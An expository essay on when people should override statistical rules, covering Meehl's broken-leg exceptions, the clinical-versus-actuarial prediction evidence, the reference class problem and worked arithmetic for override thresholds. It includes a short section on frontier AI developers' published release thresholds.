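# Broken-leg exceptions and novel situations: when people should override a rule

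## Rules, judgment and the record of their accuracy

People who decide about individual cases often have to choose between two predictions. A parole board may have a score based on a prisoner's record and the opinion of a psychiatrist who has interviewed the prisoner. If the score predicts a new offence and the psychiatrist expects none, the board must choose which prediction to follow when it grants or refuses release. Researchers have studied this choice since the 1920s. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed it in the form that has lasted in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl argued that the formula should nearly always prevail, except when there is a plain, decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular cinema-goer at home. It is hard to tell such exceptions from imagined ones, and AI companies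 now face the same difficulty when they decide whether a new model is safe to release.

A rule is a formula, score or written threshold, fixed in advance, that determines what to predict or do, such as an income limit for a tax credit. An actuarial formula is a rule fitted to past cases with known outcomes and checked on fresh cases, like an insurer's table of accident rates by age of driver. Statisticians call this check cross-validation. For example, a college might fit an equation to one year's students and then test how well it predicts the grades of the next year's intake. Accuracy usually drops on the fresh cases because the equation partly reflects chance patterns in the original sample. Clinical judgment, in any profession, means combining the evidence in one's head, as a loan officer does when reading a file and forming a view of the borrower. An override is a person's decision to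 depart from the rule in a given case, as when a board paroles someone whose score falls below its cut-off.

The base rate is how common an outcome is among all the cases to which a rule applies. If 20 of every 100 parolees reoffend, the base rate is 20%, and a forecaster who predicts that none will reoffend is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about them. Because the percentage of correct predictions can mislead like this, medical studies often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. If a score for reoffending has an AUC of 0.75, it ranks the reoffender higher in three out of four pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only ranking, not calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcome happens. A doctor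 could rank every patient's risk of dying correctly and still estimate each risk at double its true value.

### Why "use both" does not settle a disagreement

When a formula and a professional's judgment give conflicting forecasts, a decision cannot follow both. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl discussed the common reply that a sensible professional uses both methods. Grove and Meehl returned to it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). They grant that researchers get ideas from both case studies and statistics, but a dental school with conflicting forecasts for one applicant must either admit or reject the applicant.

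Averaging the two forecasts still leaves the school choosing between a formula and clinical judgment, because it has to decide how much weight each forecast should get. If it fixes the weights beforehand, it has written a new formula with the committee's opinion as one of the inputs, but if it sets them separately for each applicant, it is using clinical judgment again.

Judgment and a formula can work together, however, when people supply the facts that the formula combines. In 1941 the researcher Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatric raters supplied the items from case histories and examinations, and some items were as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgment from earlier studies, without fitting them to data. Grove and Meehl report that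 the scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatric staff, and 85% of those who did not improve, against 49%. The staff used much the same kind of impressions every day, but the scale combined them differently.

### What a fair comparison requires

Grove and Meehl left out studies in which the clinicians and the formula had predicted for different sets of people, because clinicians who may decline to predict the hard cases will look better than they are if the formula has to predict them all. They also required that both methods use the same information, or that one method's information be a subset of the other's. In most of the studies the clinicians had everything the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. Extra information therefore could not explain why the formula did better when it did, though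 it might explain the cases where the clinicians did better.

The formula can also have an unfair advantage if researchers test it on the same cases they used to fit it. They can avoid this by cross-validating or by using a formula that was never fitted to data. The earliest comparison used an unfitted formula. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 Illinois parolees, counting how many of 21 unweighted factors, such as age and type of offence, were favourable for each man. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the results at the two ends of the scale. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one offended again, and of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. According to Grove and Meehl, the prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they were undecided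 about a sizable fraction of the men.

A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin shows how little the extra information may help. Counsellors predicted college freshmen's grades after interviewing each student and reading test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies. An equation predicted the same grades from two numbers, an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors and the equation were about equally accurate for women. For men the equation did better, with a correlation of 0.45 between predicted and actual grades, compared with 0.35 for the counsellors (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

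### The record

By 1957 Meehl had counted 27 studies. The formula was clearly better in 17, about equal in 10, and worse than the clinician in none. The largest later tally, by William Grove and four colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to business failure. In an early account of it, Grove and Meehl explain that one method counted as better only if the gap was of some practical size, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, the formula was better in 64 studies, the clinician in 8, and neither in 64. The eight had no field or type of clinician in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra information. They concede that someone who trusts informal judgment could read the eight as a small set of settings where people do predict better.

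A 2006 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues compared predictions by mental health practitioners with predictions by formula. According to Recht's summary, 52% of its 48 strictest comparisons favoured the formula and 10% favoured the clinician. *Evidence-based decision making* (Mata, 2026) lists the average gain in accuracy from using the formula as 13% in that analysis and 10% in the 136 studies.

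The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students. For job performance, the average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts, even though the experts knew the jobs and often had more information. For college grades, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.48. For other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree, they were almost the same. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formulas' lead disappeared on two of the five outcomes but never reversed.

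The best evidence that judgment can match or beat rules comes from medicine. In *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with published models for predicting the course of an illness. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors, but statistically significant differences favored the doctors slightly more often than the models. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies and found that, in the first 24 hours after admission, physicians distinguished survivors from non-survivors better than scoring systems did. The physicians' diagnostic odds ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08).

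| Tally | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Person better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meehl, 1957 | 27 | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Grove and four colleagues, 2000 (from Grove and Meehl) | 136 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 (from Recht) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues, 2024 | 124 | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 2024 review counted a result as equal when the difference was not statistically significant, so a real difference in either direction could be recorded as a tie if the study was small. It also rated 39 of its 41 studies at high risk of bias. Its results concern ranking; in the four studies that compared calibration, the models did better, which matters to anyone who has to act on a stated probability. Even so, the medical results make it hard to maintain the older claim that clinicians almost never outperform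 formulas. It is fairer to say that formulas are usually as good as human judgment and often moderately better, with a clear lead in hiring and little or none in predicting the course of an illness. Grove and Meehl would add that a tie should go to the formula because it generally costs less, which is reasonable where a working formula already exists.

Most of this research compares a person's own prediction with the formula's. It does not show what happens when the person sees the formula's answer first and changes it in a few cases. Someone who predicts worse than the formula overall might still be good at choosing which answers to change.

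### Why formulas tend to win

Formulas are consistent. Given the same facts twice, a formula returns the same answer, whereas a person may lean on past achievements for one candidate and on the interview for the next. Formulas fitted to outcomes also weight each fact by how well it has predicted in the past. The lens model, which Kuncel and colleagues take from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these two advantages. In its usual form it breaks down a judge's accuracy *r*, the correlation between judgments and outcomes, as follows:

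*r* = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

*Re* is the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the available facts. *Rs* is the judge's consistency, or how closely the judgments follow the judge's usual weights. *G* is the agreement between predictions made with those usual weights and predictions made with the best weights. *C*, which represents insight, is the correlation between the part of the judgments and the part of the outcomes that the weighted sums leave unexplained.

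Suppose that *Re* is 0.6, that *G* and *Rs* are both 0.8, and that the judge has no special insight, so *C* is 0. The judge's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.38. Replacing the judge with a formula that copies the judge's usual weights raises *Rs* to 1 and accuracy to 0.48. This is why a model of a judge regularly predicts better than the judge does, which Kuncel and colleagues call one of the most striking findings in the field. Correcting the weights as well raises accuracy to 0.6. To match that figure by insight alone, the inconsistent judge would need a *C* of 0.45, and they report that measured values are typically zero or very small. Genuine exceptions can still exist when *C* is small, because *C* is an average over all cases and a decisive fact that turns up once in several hundred would hardly change it.

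Of the two advantages, consistency seems to account for much of the rules' greater accuracy. Mata cites a 1979 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in which formulas with equal weights, and even with random weights of the right sign, predicted better than expert intuition. Well-chosen weights still improve accuracy. Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights gave the best results and that simple unweighted sums did worse.

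Recht goes further and argues that, almost by definition, the formula will predict better once the parties agree to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 parolees have the same recorded history and 30 of them will reoffend. The penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a new offence, 0 for none), so lower is better. The best single forecast for the whole group is its reoffending rate, 0.3, which gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. A judge who gives members of the group different forecasts can improve on 0.21 only by knowing something about them that isn't in the data.

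The argument is sound for the best possible rule, which an observer could work out only after learning every outcome. A real formula must estimate the group rates from earlier people, and it will go wrong if those people were few, their records had gaps, or the population has since changed. A proof therefore could not settle the question, which needed decades of comparisons. Recht also objects to judging decisions by an average score, because a doctor or a judge may weigh benefits to the person that no such score includes. This is a fair complaint about what decisions should achieve, but it gives no reason to think the doctor's predictions are more accurate than the formula's.

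### Written rules for releasing AI models

The developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have written their own rules. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that require specified safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches this threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI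 commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Such a threshold is a rule but not an actuarial formula, because developers derive it from plausible routes to catastrophe and have no record of past catastrophes to fit it to. Applying it also takes judgment. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

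## What makes a broken leg a genuine exception

In his 1957 article, Meehl imagined a sociologist who uses an equation to predict whether people will go to the cinema from facts such as their age and academic field. The equation gives a probability of 0.90 that Professor X will go tonight. Then the professor's doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would abandon the 0.90 estimate without first asking for a study of how often people with fractures go to the cinema.

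Broken legs are missing from the equation because they are rare. The sociologist fitted it to 500 cases and cross-validated it on 250 more, and none of those 750 people had a broken leg. If one person in a thousand has a broken leg on a given night, it takes about 30,000 records to find 30 of them, and few researchers would collect that many for one item. But if fifty unrelated mishaps each befall one person in a thousand, about one person in twenty is affected by at least one. Grove and Meehl accept this and add that a wrong guess matters to the patient, however rare its cause.

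The sociologist can use the doctor's report anyway because a broken leg is one of many injuries and illnesses that stop people from moving about. A trip to the cinema requires moving about, and everyone has long experience of how such conditions affect such outings. This evidence comes from outside the 750 records, but there is far more of it than the records contain. The broken leg also affects only one man. If the cinema had burned down, the equation would fail for everybody, and the sociologist would need a new one.

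### The four features

Meehl listed four features of the example that justify the sociologist in overriding the equation's prediction. The broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can confirm by looking at the X-ray or the cast. It has a near-perfect correlation with staying put. It does not interact with other factors, so its effect is the same whatever else is true of the professor. And the prediction relies only on what people of every background already accept, not on a doubtful theory.

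The sociologist needs a near-perfect correlation because people are usually guessing when they judge the effect of a fact that nobody has counted. Any fact that brought the probability below one half would reverse the prediction, but a bad guess can make a weaker fact seem to do so. Suppose the professor has a heavy cold instead of a broken leg, and a friend guesses that this lowers the chance of an outing from 0.90 to 0.40. If the friend's figure is 0.2 too low, the true chance is 0.60 and the equation's prediction was right. For a man who broke his leg that day, the chance is perhaps 0.02, and even if that figure were 0.2 too low, the better prediction would be that he stays home.

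A broken leg keeps a professor home from the cinema regardless of his plans or transport, but the effect of rain depends on both. Rain may keep one professor at home because he walks to the cinema, and send another there because he had planned to play tennis. Anyone who wants to use rain in a prediction must therefore find out about their plans and transport as well.

The condition about theory excludes facts whose relevance depends on where the forecaster trained. Grove and Meehl reduce the test to two requirements. The fact must be nearly certain, and so must its link to the outcome. They note that predictions about human behaviour usually lack both. The few that have both tend to be extreme, such as Grove and Meehl's example that a person who scores 75 on repeated IQ tests will not earn a doctorate in theoretical physics.

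### The patient Jones

Meehl contrasted the professor with a patient, Jones. A formula gives Jones a 0.75 chance of success, and the staff want to reverse the prediction because of a theory about mothers. To apply such a theory, they must first interpret Jones's relationships, and two psychologists may well interpret them differently. Nobody has established how often patients of this kind fail. A mother's influence presumably depends on many other things in the patient's life, and psychologists of different schools dispute the theory. Jones's case therefore differs sharply from the professor's on Meehl's features.

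The staff nevertheless have a serious argument. The 0.75 is an average over everyone with Jones's score, and that group may include a subclass that does much worse. If 90 of every 100 such patients have an 80% success rate and the other 10 have a 30% rate, the overall rate is 75%, and a formula that cannot separate the ten from the ninety gives every patient 0.75. The staff think Jones is one of the ten. They have no table to prove it, but the sociologist had no table for broken legs either. Evidence can strongly support a belief without a counted frequency, as when a detective concludes from footprints and a broken window that the burglar came in through the kitchen. An actuary who accepts the doctor's report therefore cannot dismiss the staff merely because their subclass is missing from the records.

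The actuary can accept all of this and still ask how anyone would find out whether the staff are right, since a clinic sees few patients like Jones. If it has treated five and only two succeeded, the staff may feel vindicated, but a group with a true success rate of 75% would have two or fewer successes in five about one time in ten. The same group would have 20 or fewer successes in 50 less than once in a million times, so a result that poor would settle the question. But by then the pattern would be common enough to go into the formula, and the staff would not need an exception.

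Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, recommend that clinicians who believe a sign matters record it for every patient and let researchers test it as an item in the formula. The sign can even be an overall impression, like some items in Wittman's scale. Dawes, Faust and Meehl discuss a hospital study in which a critical care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score for severity of illness. The doctor had taken the patients' histories and examined them, and may have noticed valid signs that the score left out. But a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors' judgment did.

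A clinic can also pool all the exceptions its staff claim, whatever the reasons. At the end of his 1954 book, in a passage that Recht quotes, Meehl demanded that somebody count how often a clinician is right when saying "This one is different", and ignore the claim if the table does better. The theory about mothers may come up only once a year, but if the staff claim some kind of exception every week, they will have a track record within a year or two.

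Meehl concluded that Jones's situation is not as clear as a broken leg, so the formula stands. Later writers have not found a sharper rule. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, doubt that anyone can give a general rule for when to override, because experts who are free to do so find more exceptions than there really are. They would allow an override only in very unusual circumstances, such as when researchers already know that an extra variable would improve the formula and the expert can observe that variable's value.

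People can still deceive themselves about whether a fact is "as clear as a broken leg". A theory about mothers may seem perfectly clear to a psychologist who has taught it for twenty years. Meehl's features offer some protection, because a psychologist from a rival school should be able to confirm the fact and should agree about what follows from it. But some true exceptions will fail this test. A gifted clinician who is right about Jones for reasons that nobody else can check will have to defer to the formula, and Jones may get the wrong treatment.

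### Predicting the unprecedented from theory

A good theory, like everyday experience, can stand in for a counted frequency. Meehl allowed that a theory can predict an event that has never happened, and his example was the first atomic bomb. Nobody had set one off before July 1945, but physicists had good reason to expect it to work.

The scientists could rely on theory because experiments had tested the relevant laws in many other settings, and because they could measure the quantities the laws require, such as the mass of the plutonium and the number of neutrons each fission releases. Nothing outside the device was likely to interfere in the fraction of a second an explosion takes. Even so, the theory answered some questions better than others, and the scientists' guesses about the size of the blast varied widely.

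A theory about mothers has no comparable record of successful tests, and no instrument measures the quantities it refers to. Even a true theory might not help much. Dawes and colleagues point out that a parolee's future may depend on which old friends he runs into in his first few days out of prison. A psychologist who understood perfectly how friends lead people into crime could not use that knowledge at the parole hearing, because those encounters have not happened yet.

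Medical theory is generally weaker than physics but stronger than the psychology of mothers. Suppose a score based on pain, fever and a blood count makes appendicitis likely, but the patient had their appendix removed ten years ago. The doctor needs only elementary anatomy to overrule the score. If the doctor's reason is instead a hunch about how stress affects the bowel, the theory is much weaker, and so is the case for an override.

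### The reference class problem

The dispute over Jones is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. To estimate the probability of an event in one case, people count how often it happens in a class of similar cases. But every case belongs to many classes, and the correct frequency differs from class to class. Grove and Meehl's example is Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. Insurance tables give one figure for white men of 75. The figure is higher for those with a damaged heart valve, which Meehl had. It falls when we add that he walked five miles a day and had given up smoking, and rises again when we add that his heart muscle had thickened.

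Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, give an exact definition. Take an individual *e*, an outcome *F*, and two classes *S*₁ and *S*₂ that both contain *e*. The problem arises when neither class lies inside the other and

P(*F* | *S*₁) ≠ P(*F* | *S*₂),

that is, when the outcome has a different frequency in each. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Alfred is at a rodeo where 99% of those present failed to pay for admission. Among the former boy scouts in the crowd only 10% failed to pay, and among the Canadians a third. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there, so no one can look up the rate for people like him.

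The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised forecasters to use the narrowest class with enough members to give a stable frequency. This does not help with Alfred, because neither "Canadian" nor "former boy scout" is a subset of the other. Classes also shrink quickly as they are narrowed. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, which is more than the number of people Meehl's sociologist had.

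Group frequencies can guide a decision about an individual, even though the individual will have only one outcome. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with two six-chambered revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other five. A prisoner who must play Russian roulette once will either live or die, but still has good reason to pick the revolver with one bullet. Some psychologists have concluded that frequencies have no bearing on the individual. In another passage that Recht quotes, Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents reoffend. His reason was that this particular delinquent is certain either to reoffend or to go straight. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument by saying that if every patient really were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would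 be as useless as the statistician's table.

So a forecaster who claims an exception is still relying on a reference class, but a different one. The doctor's report moves the professor from the class of academics of his age and field to the class of people who can hardly walk. The move is safe because almost nobody in the new class will go to the cinema tonight, however one divides them by age, field or temperament. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that a proper reference class should be uniform in this way, so that no further division changes the probability. Roth and Tolbert reply that nobody can verify this from finite data, because the requirement covers every possible division. Broken legs probably come as close to Salmon's ideal as everyday knowledge allows, and Meehl's condition about interactions is a rough test for it. By contrast, the subclass in which the staff place Jones could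 easily be another mixture of patients who would do well and patients who would not.

Roth and Tolbert think that data alone cannot settle which class to use for a single individual. Their main argument is that this difficulty shrinks when people make many predictions. They call a model consistent with a class if its average prediction for the members is close to the actual rate of the outcome among them. If two models give clearly different probabilities for a sizable group, at least one must be inconsistent with that group. Suppose the formula gives each of 200 patients a 0.75 chance of success and the staff give each of them 0.30. If about 150 succeed, the staff were wrong about this group, and if about 60 succeed, the formula was. If about 105 succeed, both were wrong. Researchers can then correct whichever model failed and look for the next disagreement.

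This is a modern and more general form of the actuary's reply to the staff. It works for any kind of exception that recurs often enough to be counted, but not for Alfred or for a fact that will turn up only once. In those cases a forecaster needs knowledge gathered elsewhere, and can use Meehl's features to judge whether that knowledge is good enough.

### Three harder cases

Few real cases are as clear as the professor's or as doubtful as Jones's. The table scores three others beside them.

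| Fact that might overrule the prediction | Objective? | Near-perfect correlation? | Free of interactions? | Free of doubtful theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor has a broken leg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jones fits a theory about mothers | No | Unknown | Doubtful | No |
| A man at a club is not in staff uniform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An applicant below the cut-off has an unusual strength | Often | No | No | Mostly |
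| A patient's record lists a penicillin allergy | Partly | No | No | Yes |

The man at the club was the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. Franklin recalled that a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Roth and Tolbert treat the incident as a badly chosen reference class. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so anyone judging by race alone would have predicted that Franklin was an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms, as Franklin told her, and he was not wearing one. The missing uniform was as decisive as a broken leg, and she either failed to notice it or gave it no weight. People can miss a real exception in plain view, and here a racial stereotype contributed.

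Dawes wanted to reject weak applicants for graduate study in psychology at the University of Oregon automatically, based on their grades and test scores. Dawes and colleagues report that, to test the procedure, he told the admissions committee it would see only applicants who had passed the screening, then secretly included some who had failed it but seemed to have a particular strength that grades and scores did not reflect. The other members did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission. The committee's ratings do not measure how the applicants would have done, so the strengths might have mattered more than its members thought. Dawes and colleagues still offer a persuasive explanation, which is that for every applicant below the cut-off with some special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. When people compete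 for places, a fact that the formula omits can justify an exception only if it sets the applicant apart from those who passed.

The penicillin case is the hardest of the three. A guideline recommends the drug for an infection, but the patient's record lists an allergy to it. A doctor who saw the same patient collapse after a dose last year has something close to a broken leg. Often, though, the entry comes from a childhood rash that may have had another cause, and many real allergies fade with time. When specialists test people with such an entry, most tolerate penicillin. How much the entry means depends on the type of reaction and how long ago it happened, which is an interaction in Meehl's sense. Many doctors will still prescribe something else, and they may be right to if there is a good alternative, because a severe reaction can kill. Their reason is the harm a mistake could do, since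 even with the entry in the record, the patient would most likely take penicillin safely.

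## When overriding a rule improves decisions: the arithmetic

The penicillin decision depends on how likely the guideline is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. It is easier to start with the chance of error, assuming for now that every mistake does the same harm.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that the prediction is yes or no. Where the person and the rule agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the cases that the person flags as exceptions matter. In those, an override replaces the rule's answer with the opposite one, and exactly one of the two is right. If the person flags *n* cases and the rule is wrong in a fraction *w* of them, overriding corrects *wn* errors and creates (1 − *w*)*n* new ones. The net gain is

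*wn* − (1 − *w*)*n* = *n*(2*w* − 1),

which is positive only if *w* is more than one half. With equal costs, then, overriding helps only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the flagged cases. Three or more possible answers make the condition stricter, because a doctor who rightly rejects a score's diagnosis of appendicitis may still settle on another wrong one.

Grove and Meehl use overall accuracy to infer how often clinicians are right when they contradict a formula. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and comparative studies show that they seldom are. Suppose a formula is right in 60 cases out of 100 and a clinician in 50, and they disagree about 30. The ten-case gap must come from those 30, so the formula is right in 20 of them and the clinician in 10. When a study finds the two equally accurate, the clinician was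 right in about half of the disagreements, and overriding the formula would have gained nothing.

This doesn't prove that deliberate exceptions are usually wrong. Grove and Meehl grant that many disagreements, perhaps most, arise because clinicians weight the same facts badly and inconsistently, with no special circumstance in mind. For example, 5 of the 30 disagreements might be deliberate exceptions, with the clinician right in 4, and the other 25 might be inconsistency, with the clinician right in 6. Forbidding the deliberate exceptions would then lower the clinician's score from 50 to 47. A clinician who followed the formula except in those five cases would score 63, better than the original clinician or the formula alone. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement. If research did find such a pattern, they would advise clinicians to follow the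 formula in general and set a high threshold for departing from it.

### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose a bank's formula approves 1,000 people for a loan. Ten of them are real exceptions, who will default because of a decisive event the formula leaves out, such as a fire that destroyed an uninsured shop last week. The formula is right about 90% of the other 990, so 891 will repay and 99 will default for ordinary reasons. A loan officer reads every file and can refuse anyone. The officer spots nine of the ten exceptions but also flags 5% of the ordinary applicants, about 50 people, for reasons unrelated to whether they will repay.

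Even an officer who catches 90% of the exceptions and wrongly suspects only one ordinary applicant in twenty can make the bank's decisions worse by overriding the formula. This officer flags 59 people, of whom 9 are exceptions and 50 are ordinary applicants. About 45 of the ordinary applicants would have repaid, so the formula is wrong about only 14 of the 59, or 24%. Refusing all 59 avoids 14 defaults but turns away 45 good borrowers, and the number of correct decisions falls from 891 to 860.

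The officer does harm because ordinary applicants outnumber exceptions by 99 to 1. Meehl and Rosen (1955) described the same problem in psychological testing in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. A test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives a medical example, a hypothetical test that errs in 10% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. If 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the test identifies nine of them but also flags 99 healthy people.

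To find the officer's break-even point, let *f* be the share of ordinary applicants flagged. Of every 100 such flags, 90 turn away a good borrower and 10 happen to stop a bad one, a net loss of 80. The nine exceptions caught must make up for this:

9 = 0.8 × 990 × *f*

This gives an *f* of about 1.1%, or 11 people instead of 50. Catching the tenth exception too would raise the tolerable rate only to about 1.3%.

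| Who decides | Exceptions caught | Ordinary applicants flagged | Errors corrected | Errors created | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 891 |
| The officer | 9 | 50 | 14 | 45 | 860 |
| The officer at break-even | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 891 |
| A stricter officer | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 893 |
| A perfect spotter of exceptions | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 901 |

The stricter officer misses four real exceptions but still makes more correct decisions than the first officer, who misses only one. Even perfect recognition of exceptions would add only ten correct decisions in a thousand, while the first officer's overrides reduce the number by 31. This is why a high threshold for overriding the rule makes sense when exceptions are rare.

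With the same skill, the first officer would break even if about 43 of the 1,000 applicants were real exceptions, and would clearly improve decisions if 100 were. Some ability to spot ordinary defaulters would also help, but to break even that way, about 20 of the 50 ordinary applicants flagged would have to be future defaulters, four times as many as expected by chance. Some people may be that good. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study in which a subset of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. However, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites another in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

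The officer is unlikely to notice the damage. Grove and Meehl think that clinicians dwell on mistakes by the formula that they could have prevented, and forget the mistakes they would have added. They quote the economist Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". The loan officer also can't see which refusals were mistakes, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

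### How many exceptions there can be

Meehl warned in 1957 that a clinician must not claim exceptions too often. Behind the warning is a ceiling that follows from the rule's own success rate. Suppose the rule succeeds in a fraction *p* of all cases, and someone claims that it succeeds in only a fraction *r* of some subclass. If the subclass makes up a share *s* of all cases, the rule's failures inside it come to *s*(1 − *r*) of the total. They cannot exceed the rule's failures everywhere, which are 1 − *p*, so

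*s* ≤ (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*).

Of the patients who share Jones's score, 75% succeed. Suppose the staff believe that some of these patients belong to a group with a 30% success rate. That group can include at most 0.25/0.70, or about 36%, of the patients with this score, and it can be that large only if everyone outside it succeeds. If the staff put half of the patients in the group, they contradict the formula's record, and this can be shown without examining any patients.

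The same reasoning limits how often people can override a rule and still improve accuracy. The rule must fail in more than half of the overridden cases (*r* < 1/2), so the share of overrides must be below 2(1 − *p*). The bank's formula is right 89.1% of the time, so an officer who refuses more than about 22% of approved applicants will reduce accuracy. Even an officer who refused 300 people and caught all 109 future defaulters would also turn away 191 good borrowers.

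A manager can therefore catch the most excessive overriding just by counting overrides. But the officer in the example does harm while flagging under 6% of applicants, far below the ceiling. The check also needs an up-to-date value of *p*. Recht points out that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. When a rule's success rate has fallen, there can be more genuine exceptions than the original rate implies.

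### When one mistake costs more than the other

A bank usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan. Let *k* be the cost of following the rule when it is wrong, divided by the cost of overriding it when it is right. If the chance that the rule is wrong is *w*, following it has an expected cost of *kw*, and overriding it has an expected cost of 1 − *w*. Overriding is better when *kw* is greater than 1 − *w*, which means when

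*w* > 1/(1 + *k*).

When *k* is 1, the threshold is 50%, as in the earlier condition. It falls to 20% when *k* is 4 and to 1% when *k* is 99. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used the benefits and risks of a medical treatment to derive this kind of threshold for giving it.

The officer's overrides make money once *k* exceeds 45/14, or about 3.2. If a default costs five times the profit on a good loan, avoiding 14 defaults saves as much as 70 good loans would earn. The officer gives up 45 good loans to do this, so the bank gains the profit on 25. About three out of four of the officer's refusals are still mistaken, and the bank makes fewer correct decisions than it would with the formula alone. Judging the officer by the percentage of correct decisions would therefore lead the bank to end a profitable practice.

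The ratios can be larger in medicine. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* uses illustrative harm scores of 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for one that doctors detect and treat, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. Failing to intervene on a sick patient is 80 points worse than intervening, and intervening on a healthy one is 5 points worse than doing nothing, so *k* is 16 and a doctor should act on a risk of about 6%, even though about 94% of patients at that risk do not have the disease. The same reasoning applies to the doctor who avoids penicillin. If one such patient in twenty would have a severe reaction, avoiding the drug is right as long as a reaction is more than 19 times as bad as getting the second-choice antibiotic needlessly.

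An officer can excuse almost any record of overrides by claiming a high enough value of *k*. If only one refusal in a hundred is right, the officer has only to maintain that a default is more than 99 times as bad as a lost customer. People can count defaults, but the value of *k* is often a matter of opinion, especially when the feared error is a catastrophe that has never happened, as it can be when deciding whether to release an AI model.

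Assuming that both kinds of error are equally harmful sets *k* to 1, which is usually wrong. It is better to write the ratio down before the cases arrive and use it both for decisions to treat and for decisions to withhold treatment. With a *k* of 16, a doctor may override a model to treat someone when the chance of disease is only 6%. But to withhold a treatment that the model recommends, the same doctor must be about 94% sure that the patient is healthy. A doctor who cites the greater harm of a missed disease in the first situation but ignores it in the second is using *k* as an excuse to override the model.

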